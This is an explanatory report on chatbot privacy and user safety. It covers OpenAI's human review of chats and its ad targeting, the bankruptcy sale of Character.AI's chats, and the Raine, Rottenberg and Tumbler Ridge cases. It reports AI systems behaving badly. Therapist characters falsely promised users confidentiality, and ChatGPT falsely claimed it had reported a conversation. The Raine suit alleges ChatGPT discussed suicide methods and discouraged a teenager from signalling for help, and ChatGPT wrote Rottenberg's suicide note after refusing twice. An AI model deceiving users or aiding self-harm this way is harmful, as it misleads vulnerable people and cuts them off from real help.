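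On a standard benchmark, the public version found about 98% of the personal information it was looking for. This is impressive, but the misses add up over a long conversation. If the filter has a 98% chance of catching each detail, and a conversation contains 20 of them, the chance that it catches them all is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

At least one would get through in about a third of such conversations. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they won't be in practice. OpenAI uses a specially trained version internally that may do better, but real conversations may also be messier than the benchmark.

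A bigger limitation is that none of the categories covers a diagnosis, a debt or an affair. Even if it worked perfectly, the filter could let through "I'm the only vet on the island and I've started drinking before surgery", which identifies the writer to everyone who lives there. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool" and can miss uncommon identifiers, especially in short texts. The company also acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can reach the reviewers.

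OpenAI's default settings allow all this. The company may use conversations from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user opts out, though it excludes business accounts by default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six developers and found that all of them trained on users' chats by default, some without offering any way to opt out.

ChatGPT users can opt out under "Data controls" in the settings or through OpenAI's privacy portal. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out covers only new conversations, so someone who opts out after reading about Project Lily doesn't withdraw earlier ones. If a user who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Under this policy, even if Allan Brooks had opted out, he could have made his whole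 conversation available for training by following the support team's advice to give bad answers a thumbs-down.

Temporary chats are safer, since OpenAI doesn't use them for training, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

When 404 Media asked where OpenAI told users that people might read their chats, the company didn't answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page. OpenAI states in a December 2026 version of its help page that a "limited number" of authorised staff and service providers may access conversations to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. They may also access conversations for other reasons, such as investigating abuse, even if the user has opted out. Few readers would guess that "limited number" means hundreds of people, though that is arguably limited for a product of this size. OpenAI's explanation of model training, published in March, didn't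 mention human readers, although a user deciding whether to opt out would be more likely to read it than the help page.

Other companies handle this differently. According to Constantin, Anthropic uses human review for people who have switched the relevant setting on, and Google's Gemini carries a notice that humans review some saved chats. A notice like Google's takes almost no effort to add and lets people decide what to type with that in mind. OpenAI's help page advises users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed, but that advice would be much more useful beside the box where they type.

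OpenAI may also have had a legal duty to be clearer. Constantin cites a 2025 ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice that a company must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify them. On that reading, the duty applies even when usernames are removed. Two days after 404 Media's report, two users filed a proposed class action in the United States. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were.

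Project Lily is separate from the teams that look for threats and signs of self-harm, so a contractor may read a desperate message mainly to judge the tone of ChatGPT's reply.

### Advertising based on conversations

A company can use a conversation to target ads without showing the conversation to anyone. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to decide which ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, confirms that it still did so in December 2026. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that the policy covers text and voice conversations, but not users in the UK, the EU or South Korea. Meta has said it won't use conversations about sensitive topics, including health, political views and sexual orientation.

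That exclusion depends on a program recognising the topic. "What can I eat for under 300 calories?" may be a question about cooking or a symptom of anorexia. The study of American women points out that it is unclear how Meta will apply its rule. If the program gets it wrong, the user could see weight-loss ads in a different app days later without knowing that the conversation was the reason, and anyone looking at her screen could see them too.

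OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear only on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, below the chatbot's reply. OpenAI labels them and says they don't influence the answers.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how OpenAI chooses them. Advertisers bid in an auction that also takes into account how relevant each ad is to the conversation, and the winner pays a price set by the next-best offer. In a simple version, each ad's score is:

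score = bid × relevance

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT he is two months behind on his rent (the numbers that follow are invented). A furniture shop bids $2.00 for a click, but its ad has a relevance of only 0.2, so it scores 0.4. A lender bids $1.00 with a relevance of 0.9, scores 0.9 and wins. It pays about $0.44, the lowest bid that would have matched the shop's score. The more clearly the man describes his trouble, the more relevant the loan ad becomes, whether or not borrowing would be good for him. OpenAI has to keep out harmful offers another way, such as by restricting who can advertise.

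*Queering the Audits* (2026) reports the same worry among four workshop participants, who considered an imaginary chatbot that chose ads based on users' intimate disclosures. They feared it would show casino promotions to people who had mentioned a gambling problem. The exercise was hypothetical, so it is not evidence that any current product does this.

When OpenAI announced its test of ads in ChatGPT, it said it wouldn't show them to users it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". But a rule about where ads appear doesn't determine who can advertise. By August, OpenAI was accepting some health and finance advertisers. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules since March, so what a user had read in the spring would have been out of date by the end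 of the summer.

Users can turn off personalised ads, which may draw on past chats and memory. They will still see ads chosen from the current chat, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls*. In the EU, personalised ads require consent. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that without it OpenAI can still use the current conversation, the user's location and device type, and the time of day. Switching off personalisation would make little difference for the man behind on his rent, because he has just described the problem in the current chat.

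OpenAI doesn't give advertisers access to conversations and says they receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. This protection is valuable, but a click can still reveal something about the user. Advertisers can provide hints about which conversations they want their ads to appear in. If a law firm aims an ad at people considering divorce, it can reasonably guess that anyone who reaches its website through that ad is considering one.

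Zoltan found no ads in Claude, Perplexity or the Gemini app in December 2026, though Google was hiring someone to bring them to Gemini. Microsoft's Copilot does show ads, and it chooses them based on the whole conversation in a session.

People usually have to pay for a more expensive ChatGPT plan to avoid ads, which is hardest for those who are short of money. The EU policy also lists a free version without ads, but with additional restrictions. Outside the EU, someone who turns to ChatGPT because they can't afford a financial adviser is likely to be on a plan that uses their questions to help choose ads.

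## The Character.AI bankruptcy: who receives users' confidences

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a companion chatbot service that people use for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy in the United States and offered the service for sale, along with its users' conversations. Even users who choose their privacy settings carefully have no say in who owns the company.

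### What people told the characters

On Character.AI, people talk to characters that they or other users have created. Some imitate celebrities or historical figures, and others act as friends, lovers or therapists. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, people talk with them for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the service had 12 million monthly users by October and that they typically spent two hours a day on it.

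Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe may reveal little more than which ingredients they have. People use Character.AI for the conversation itself, and its design encourages them to continue it. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) describes how three dots appear before a character's reply, as they would if a friend were typing. The company also emails people after a chat to say "Therapy bot sent you a message".

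The stored chats are therefore unusually intimate. They cover self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and include explicit sexual conversations with both adults and children, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Some of the material is invented, since many people come to role-play, but it can still be harmful because a stranger can't easily tell whether a user who describes an affair is confessing or playing a part.

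### The therapist character's promise

Hengesbach and Winters, who work for two American consumer groups, tested five of the most used therapist and psychiatrist characters. Posing as a user who was unhappy with an antidepressant, they asked each one, "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?" All five promised to keep the conversation private. One replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." The psychiatrist character put aside an imaginary notebook and made an exception only if the user or someone else was at risk of harm. Real psychiatrists make a similar exception, which probably made the promise more convincing.

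The promises were false, since the company's terms allowed it to "distribute… commercialize and otherwise use" whatever users typed, and there didn't appear to be a way to opt out of training. The company did tell users, in a line at the bottom of the screen, to treat everything the characters wrote as fiction, which, read literally, includes the promises. But someone who has just asked a sincere question and received a direct answer is unlikely to look for small print that cancels it, and one character's profile described it as "a licensed therapist".

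Five characters are a small sample, but the result isn't surprising. A model playing a therapist will promise confidentiality because therapists do. The characters had no control over what the company did with the chats, just as ChatGPT had no way to start the human review it promised Allan Brooks. Character.AI could have prevented much of this fairly cheaply by making characters break character whenever someone asked who could read the chat.

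Someone who buys a therapist's practice generally takes on the duty of confidentiality along with the files, but the characters' promises created no such duty for a buyer of Character.AI.

### From the bankruptcy filing to the privacy ombudsman

The company filed on 12 October under Chapter 11, which lets a business deal with its debts under court supervision and sell what it owns. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that the chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, difficulty becoming profitable and investors' worries about lawsuits. He told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

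In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims. These terms attract buyers because they don't become liable for claims against the seller. But a user whom a character misled about privacy could end up with a claim against a company that has little money left, while the buyer holds the chats.

On 14 October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice that quoted the therapist character's promise. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that they were reserving the right to object to a sale but had not yet objected. They also set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. Three weeks later the company filed a 48-page template contract for bidders. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*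 (2026) found none of the nine conditions in it.

The next dispute was over whether the court needed a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises it on a sale of personal information. American bankruptcy law calls for one when a company wants to sell personal information that its privacy policy forbids it to pass on. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argued that its policy permitted the transfer. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked on 27 October for an ombudsman.

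The policy included the sentence "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", which most readers would take to rule out an auction. Many companies' policies make an exception for a sale of the whole business, and Character.AI evidently interpreted its own policy as making the same exception.

The US Trustee also asked the company to document earlier versions of the policy and how it had told users about changes, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026). The request was sensible because a person who confided in a character in 2023 could rely only on the 2023 policy.

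At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon didn't require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one. The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November, according to a list of court filings in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). She had 13 days before the auction to study the data of millions of people. She can advise the judge on how a sale would affect their privacy, but he makes the decision.

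### The $10 million opening bid

By then the company had chosen an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities. This kind of bid, known as a "stalking horse", sets a minimum price for the auction. In return, Smirks and Pangs would collect $350,000 if the company sold to someone else.

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract made the sale conditional on a court order allowing users' chats to be transferred "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The order had to protect the buyer from liability for users' earlier conversations and couldn't impose obligations that the buyer hadn't accepted. Character.AI gave the buyer assurances about consent, age checks and minors, but these expired when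 the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after the sale.

Any lasting protection specific to this sale would therefore have to come from the judge. If he asked for too much, the buyer could walk away, which is a serious threat mainly when there are no other bidders.

A buyer would understandably not want to ask for fresh consent, because most people ignore emails about privacy and many users had probably forgotten they had an account. But if someone told a character about suicidal thoughts three years ago and never returned, it is hard to treat their silence as permission to give the conversation to a new company.

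Users also couldn't have found out who was behind the bid. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential, arguing that disclosure could expose its investment strategy. The judge approved the opening bid on condition that the company name the backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

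### The objection by 42 attorneys general

A few days after the company filed the signed contract, a larger coalition of 42 attorneys general, representing 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the court to reject its terms. They said there were more than 21 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million were registered to minors. The true number of minors is probably higher, since children can enter a false date of birth.

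Under the proposed terms, the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and it could resell the chats. The attorneys general wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. They also pointed out that federal law requires a company to get verified permission from a parent before sharing the personal details of a child under 13.

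Each chat came with the user's profile, IP address and possibly other location data, plus internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. If these scores reflect signs of self-harm or distress, they amount to a list of vulnerable people. The company may have created the scores to keep those people safe, and a buyer could use them for the same purpose, but a lender or a seller of diet pills might also find them useful.

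State privacy and consumer laws would still apply to whoever ran the service, and the attorneys general argued that bankruptcy didn't free Character.AI from them either. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), therefore went a little too far when she described bankruptcy in EPIC's *AI Weekly* as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". But the contract lacked a specific commitment that a user could read and a court could enforce. Without one, a state might have to wait until the buyer misused the data and then prove that the misuse broke a general law.

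### What Smirks and Pangs and Disney bought

The company announced the auction result on 2 December. Smirks and Pangs had won the platform, but for much more than its opening bid. Disney had won a separate deal for some of the technology.

| | Opening bid for the platform | Winning bid for the platform | Disney's deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10 million | $24.7 million | $20 million price |
| Total value | $10 million plus certain liabilities | Over $32 million | $20 million |
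| Main assets | App, brand and AI models | App, brand and AI models | A licence to certain technology and other intellectual property, plus certain company claims |
| Users' chats | Included | Included, except those from under-18 accounts, according to the company | Excluded |

The two figures for the winning bid differ by more than $7 million, which The News International calls "non-cash consideration". In bankruptcy sales, this can include taking over some of the seller's debts. The cash comes to about $1.18 for each of the 21 million American accounts, and it also pays for the app, the brand and the models.

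The $24.7 million is also roughly what Character.AI was losing every three months. A new owner will have to cut costs or make more money from users, and either could affect their safety. Disney has said it will hire most of the company's workforce, so the new owner may also have to run the service without many of the people who know it best.

Disney's licence lasts indefinitely but isn't exclusive, so Smirks and Pangs can use the same technology. Disney had previously ordered Character.AI to stop using its characters without permission.

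### The company's answer to the states

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, would keep the service running and receive the data so that people could still reach their accounts, characters and old chats. It also said that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data.

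The first part of this answer is somewhat persuasive. If nobody bought the service and the company deleted everything, people would lose characters they had talked to every day for years, which could be very painful for someone with few friends. Most users who still chat every evening would presumably choose to keep their accounts if asked.

The argument is much weaker for people who have stopped using the service, because they gain little from uninterrupted access. The states' figure of over 21 million appears to come from Kentucky's count of accounts created, while Character.AI had 12 million monthly users worldwide. Even if all 12 million were American and had one account each, about nine million American accounts would go unused in a typical month. The buyer could exclude the chats in unused accounts from the purchase, or keep them locked and delete them if the user didn't return within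 a year.

A company can also run an app and sell its data. Because the buyer intends to operate Character.AI, an immediate resale is less likely, but only a binding condition would prevent a later one if the buyer's plans change or there is another bankruptcy.

The exclusion of under-18 accounts addresses one of the states' main demands. It doesn't contradict the states' figure of 2.1 million, because they were objecting to the opening terms and the company was describing the winning bid. But the exclusion's effect depends heavily on how the company identifies these accounts. If the company uses current registered age, someone who confided in a character at 15 in 2023 and is now 18 would count as an adult. The attorneys general asked the court to protect chats that people had written as minors. To do that, Character.AI would have to compare the date of each chat with the user's date of birth,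 and even that wouldn't identify children who had lied about their age.

The company didn't explain in its announcement what would happen to the children's accounts it kept back. It stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with characters in November 2025, so there is little reason to keep those chats running. But deleting them all immediately could destroy evidence for lawsuits.

The judge hadn't approved either deal by early December. He was due to consider both on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete them around the end of the month.

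### What deleted chats leave behind in a model

The models that Smirks and Pangs is buying may have been trained on children's chats, even if the chats themselves are kept out of the sale. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. Jones reports that Kentucky alleges the company used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. The state also alleges that Character.AI failed to get verifiable consent from the parents of children under 13.

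These are allegations, but the company acknowledges in its training documentation that it trains models on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal information. It is still unclear whether the training data included the chats of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old whose mother sued the company over his death.

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that it gets better at predicting text. The model can memorise parts of the conversations it is trained on, even though it doesn't store them as separate files. Suppose the only vet on an island told a character that she had started drinking before surgery. If the model memorised her message, someone who typed the first half might get the second half back. Deleting the original chat from the company's database would not change the model's numbers.

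Models are more likely to memorise passages that appear many times than something one person typed once, so most individual confessions probably can't be recovered. Those that people repeated, such as a story someone told a character every night, may be most at risk. Jones notes that European data protection authorities have warned that people can sometimes extract personal information from models.

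Even if nobody can recover a word of the chats, the company may still have benefited from using them. A character that has learned how to keep lonely teenagers talking from thousands of their chats remains good at it after the company deletes the messages.

For this reason, American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, obtained such an order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss programme for children. The companies had to destroy specified children's data and any models or algorithms built with personal information Kurbo had collected from children under 13. An FTC order against Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, required it to destroy models and algorithms built with users' biometric information.

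The attorneys general cited these orders and asked Judge Shannon to leave certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, out of the sale. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models. The orders are relevant, but they came from a consumer protection agency acting against companies it accused of collecting data improperly. Judge Shannon is overseeing a bankruptcy in which creditors are waiting for money, and no court has yet ruled on Kentucky's claims. A chatbot business loses much of its value without its models, so excluding them might end the sale.

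It may be possible to exclude only some of the models. According to the states, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records of where the transferred training data for each model came from and which consents applied. If the records are good enough, the ombudsman or another expert could identify models trained without children's chats and let the buyer keep those. Checking the records would probably take longer than the few weeks the court had allowed for the sale.

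The states objected separately to Disney's licence, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). The licence raises a similar problem because, although Disney won't receive any chats, it could still receive traces of them if the licensed technology includes models trained on those chats. Google also obtained a licence to Character.AI's language model technology in August 2024, so an order to delete Character.AI's models might not cover every copy.

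## Flagged messages and no human response: the Raine case and OpenAI's review process

Internal risk scores like Character.AI's can protect users only if somebody acts on them. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in their son Adam's ChatGPT conversations for self-harm and that the company never stepped in. Adam, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025.

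### What the Raine complaint alleges

The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. The fullest account of Adam's conversations is the *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the family's lawyers. Its claims are allegations, and the lawyers chose the excerpts.

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with subjects such as geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely, and that the thought of suicide calmed him when his anxiety was bad. It replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. Its memory had recorded that he was 16 and that he called it his "primary lifeline".

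According to the complaint, ChatGPT later discussed methods of suicide with him and, in his last days, offered to help him write a note to his parents. Fortune (2025) reports the allegation that after an attempt in March, he asked ChatGPT how to hide the marks and it told him.

At one point Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". Adam lived with his parents, so ChatGPT could have steered him toward human help at that moment by encouraging him to talk to them, without a review team.

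Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

A classifier of this kind estimates whether a message is about self-harm, so a school essay on *Hamlet* could score highly, and a score of 90% doesn't mean a 90% chance that the writer will attempt suicide. But such a sharp rise in one teenager's messages was a good reason for a person to read them.

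The last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. Anyone who had read the earlier conversations would have understood what the photograph meant, so the program apparently scored it without using those conversations.

The complaint presents all of these as scores that OpenAI's systems produced while Adam was using ChatGPT. But it also refers to OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that outside developers can use to score text and images, so the lawyers may have produced some of the figures by running Adam's conversations through it afterwards. That would weaken the claim that OpenAI had the warnings at the time, but not the claim that it could have got them.

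Even if the scores existed at the time, OpenAI may have had nobody to receive them. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since ChatGPT already refused to reproduce song lyrics and had once refused to make Adam a picture of a celebrity. This comparison is weaker than it looks because refusing to draw a celebrity hurts nobody, while a suicidal teenager may feel even more alone if their confidant suddenly stops answering.

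OpenAI seems to have had a similar concern. The complaint says that in May 2024 the company replaced an instruction to refuse requests about self-harm with one to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood". The change is defensible, but a product that keeps suicidal people talking has a much greater need for a way to bring in someone else.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. Its lawyers said ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. They also said he had told ChatGPT that people ignored his repeated requests for help, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

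Both sides' figures could be right. ChatGPT could have suggested a helpline 100 times while nobody at OpenAI read any of the conversations. A user who keeps writing about suicide after dozens of suggestions is unlikely to act on the next one. OpenAI could have counted the suggestions that hadn't worked and treated a high count as a reason for human review.

If people did ignore Adam's cries for help, an alert to someone close to him might not have saved him. But a parent can miss a teenager's hint much more easily than a company's message that mentions self-harm.

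Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company pointed out that Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. His vulnerability therefore predated ChatGPT, but ChatGPT may still have made a difference. As with Allan Brooks, nobody can know what would have happened with a different product.

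OpenAI also argued that Adam broke its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports. The family disputes this account. The argument is a poor basis for product design, whatever its legal merit, because people who are thinking about suicide often hide it.

Families with similar claims were still fighting OpenAI in San Francisco in early December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

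### Sophie Rottenberg and "Harry"

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst who moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, in the autumn of 2024. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself. Her parents helped her find a therapist and doctors, but none of them knew she was suicidal before she died by suicide in early February 2025.

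She had told ChatGPT. She had used a prompt from Reddit to instruct it to act as a therapist called Harry. Her parents learned this months later, when her best friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations.

When Rottenberg mentioned suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT called her brave and gave her a six-step plan. It told her to seek professional support, write down emergency contacts and call 988, the American crisis line. It's unclear whether she called. Her mother, Laura Reiley, thinks the advice was easy to ignore because it came as a long list of bullet points.

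Rottenberg also asked ChatGPT to write a suicide note. It refused twice, then wrote one the third time, and she left it for her parents. Her first request was already about as clear a warning as a user can give, but a refusal alone doesn't get anyone to check on the person who asked.

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said ChatGPT responded to Rottenberg's requests but not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have begun with the suicidal thoughts and asked why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist about them.

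Reiley believes that without ChatGPT her daughter would have confided more in other people and might still be alive. This is plausible because talking to Harry may have given Rottenberg enough relief to keep hiding her struggles. But Rottenberg was also deeply ashamed of them, so she might have told nobody even without ChatGPT. The log doesn't contain enough evidence to determine which is more likely.

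### The steps between a message and a person

For a suicidal user to hear from someone who can help, the company has to detect the danger, rank the case against others, have a person review it, choose someone to contact and reach them. The contact then has to respond. OpenAI described most of its current process in blog posts in April and May 2026. The company treats danger to the user differently from danger to others.

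| Step | The user may harm themselves | The user may harm others |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automated systems scan conversations | Automated systems scan conversations |
| Ranking | Systems pick out "serious" concerns | Staff set aside low-risk cases and pass on serious ones |
| Human review | Trained staff review a case before any alert | Trained staff review it, and investigate serious cases further |
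| Choice of contact | A trusted contact or a teenager's parent, if the accounts are set up for it | Police, if the risk is imminent and credible |
| Contact | A short notification, while ChatGPT suggests helplines to the user | A report to police |
| Response | Depends on the contact, or on the user calling a helpline | Depends on police |

Detection has probably improved the most since Adam Raine's death. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. Asking how to find a new home for a cat is ordinary, but it's more worrying if the person wrote last week that they couldn't go on. A safety summary lets ChatGPT connect the two.

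OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% across separate conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates. A rise from 20% to 30% is a 50% improvement, and so is a rise from 60% to 90%, but the first would leave ChatGPT failing most of the time. The tests measured ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show whether more users in danger reached a person.

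Ranking determines which cases a busy reviewer sees first. A novelist might send one message about suicide that scores 95%, while a teenager sends 20 messages in a week that score about 55%. Ranking single messages would put the novelist first, but ranking by the whole week's messages would probably put the teenager first, and would have had a better chance of identifying Adam Raine. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that its reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and patterns over time, but they can do this only for accounts that the automated systems have already flagged.

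Human review may be the weakest part of the process. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group has to work through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. OpenAI says it tries to take less than an hour to review cases that could lead to an alert to a trusted contact, but its announcement doesn't include figures on how often the team meets that target. The two accounts may describe different periods or different queues.

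Deciding whom to contact is hardest when the user is an adult. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can name one adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's systems detect a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start the conversation. A reviewer then decides whether to send the alert. The alert says only that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, and includes none of the conversation. OpenAI already had similar alerts for parents who have linked their account to a teenager's.

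This design is sensible because the user agrees to it in advance and keeps some privacy. But it's off by default, and the people who most need it may be the least likely to set it up. Someone as ashamed as Rottenberg might not have named anyone. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention expert at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a user can also switch to an account without a trusted contact, and that it could hurt if the chosen person doesn't accept. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers.

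ChatGPT could suggest the feature earlier, when someone first mentions poor sleep or anxiety. Rottenberg was talking openly to her parents about both in the autumn, and naming her mother might have felt like a small step then.

For everyone else, the main route to a person is a helpline. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the UK and a directory of helplines elsewhere. This is quick and private, and it costs OpenAI almost nothing, but the user still has to contact the helpline, which is the hardest step. ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had reported his conversation. A similar claim would be especially dangerous to a suicidal user, who might wait for help instead of seeking it.

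Even when an alert is delivered, the recipient may be asleep, on a flight or unsure what to say. OpenAI includes a link to expert advice on sensitive conversations, which helps recipients who are unsure what to say.

### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for telling police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, as DW reports. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

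The first steps of escalation had worked in this case. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and human reviewers examined it. They banned it for breaking the usage rules but didn't tell the police, because they hadn't found "credible and imminent planning".

Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen employees reviewed the shooter's ChatGPT activity and some of them wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. This account needs some caution because the firm is suing OpenAI on the Raines' behalf and is relaying other people's reporting. However, Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that OpenAI confirmed it had considered a referral.

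Outsiders can't easily judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time. Many people write violent things to a chatbot and never hurt anyone, and everyone who reviews this user's account now knows what she did. The conversations could show how specific her plans were, but OpenAI refused to share them with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). British Columbia sued the company in California that September. In October, The Canadian Press (2026) reported that OpenAI was also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents.

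OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today because it had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to consider the risk imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.

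O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had worked with experts to refine its criteria "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force before February, the company could have applied them to recently banned accounts and perhaps found this one in time. Her letter doesn't mention any such check. Rechecking recent bans whenever a company lowers its threshold would be an easy precaution, since reviewers have already read the worst of those conversations.

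The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. After police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed. Banning a dangerous user protects the company's service but not the people around that user, and it may make the user harder to monitor if they return under another name.

The threshold for police referral covers only danger to other people. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports that OpenAI said in 2025 it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. So even under the new criteria, OpenAI probably wouldn't have referred Adam Raine's or Sophie Rottenberg's case to the police.

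### How many reviewers it would take

One proposal is to have a person read every conversation that suggests someone may be planning suicide. A rough calculation shows how large that task would be.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company described changes to how ChatGPT responds to distress. NPR reports the estimate OpenAI released that autumn, that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". If that share still holds, the number of people is:

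1.2 billion × 0.0015 = 1.8 million a week

The rest of the calculation assumes that the classifier flags 90% of the people who show these signs (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else (a specificity of 99.9%). It also assumes that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged person and reads for 35 hours a week.

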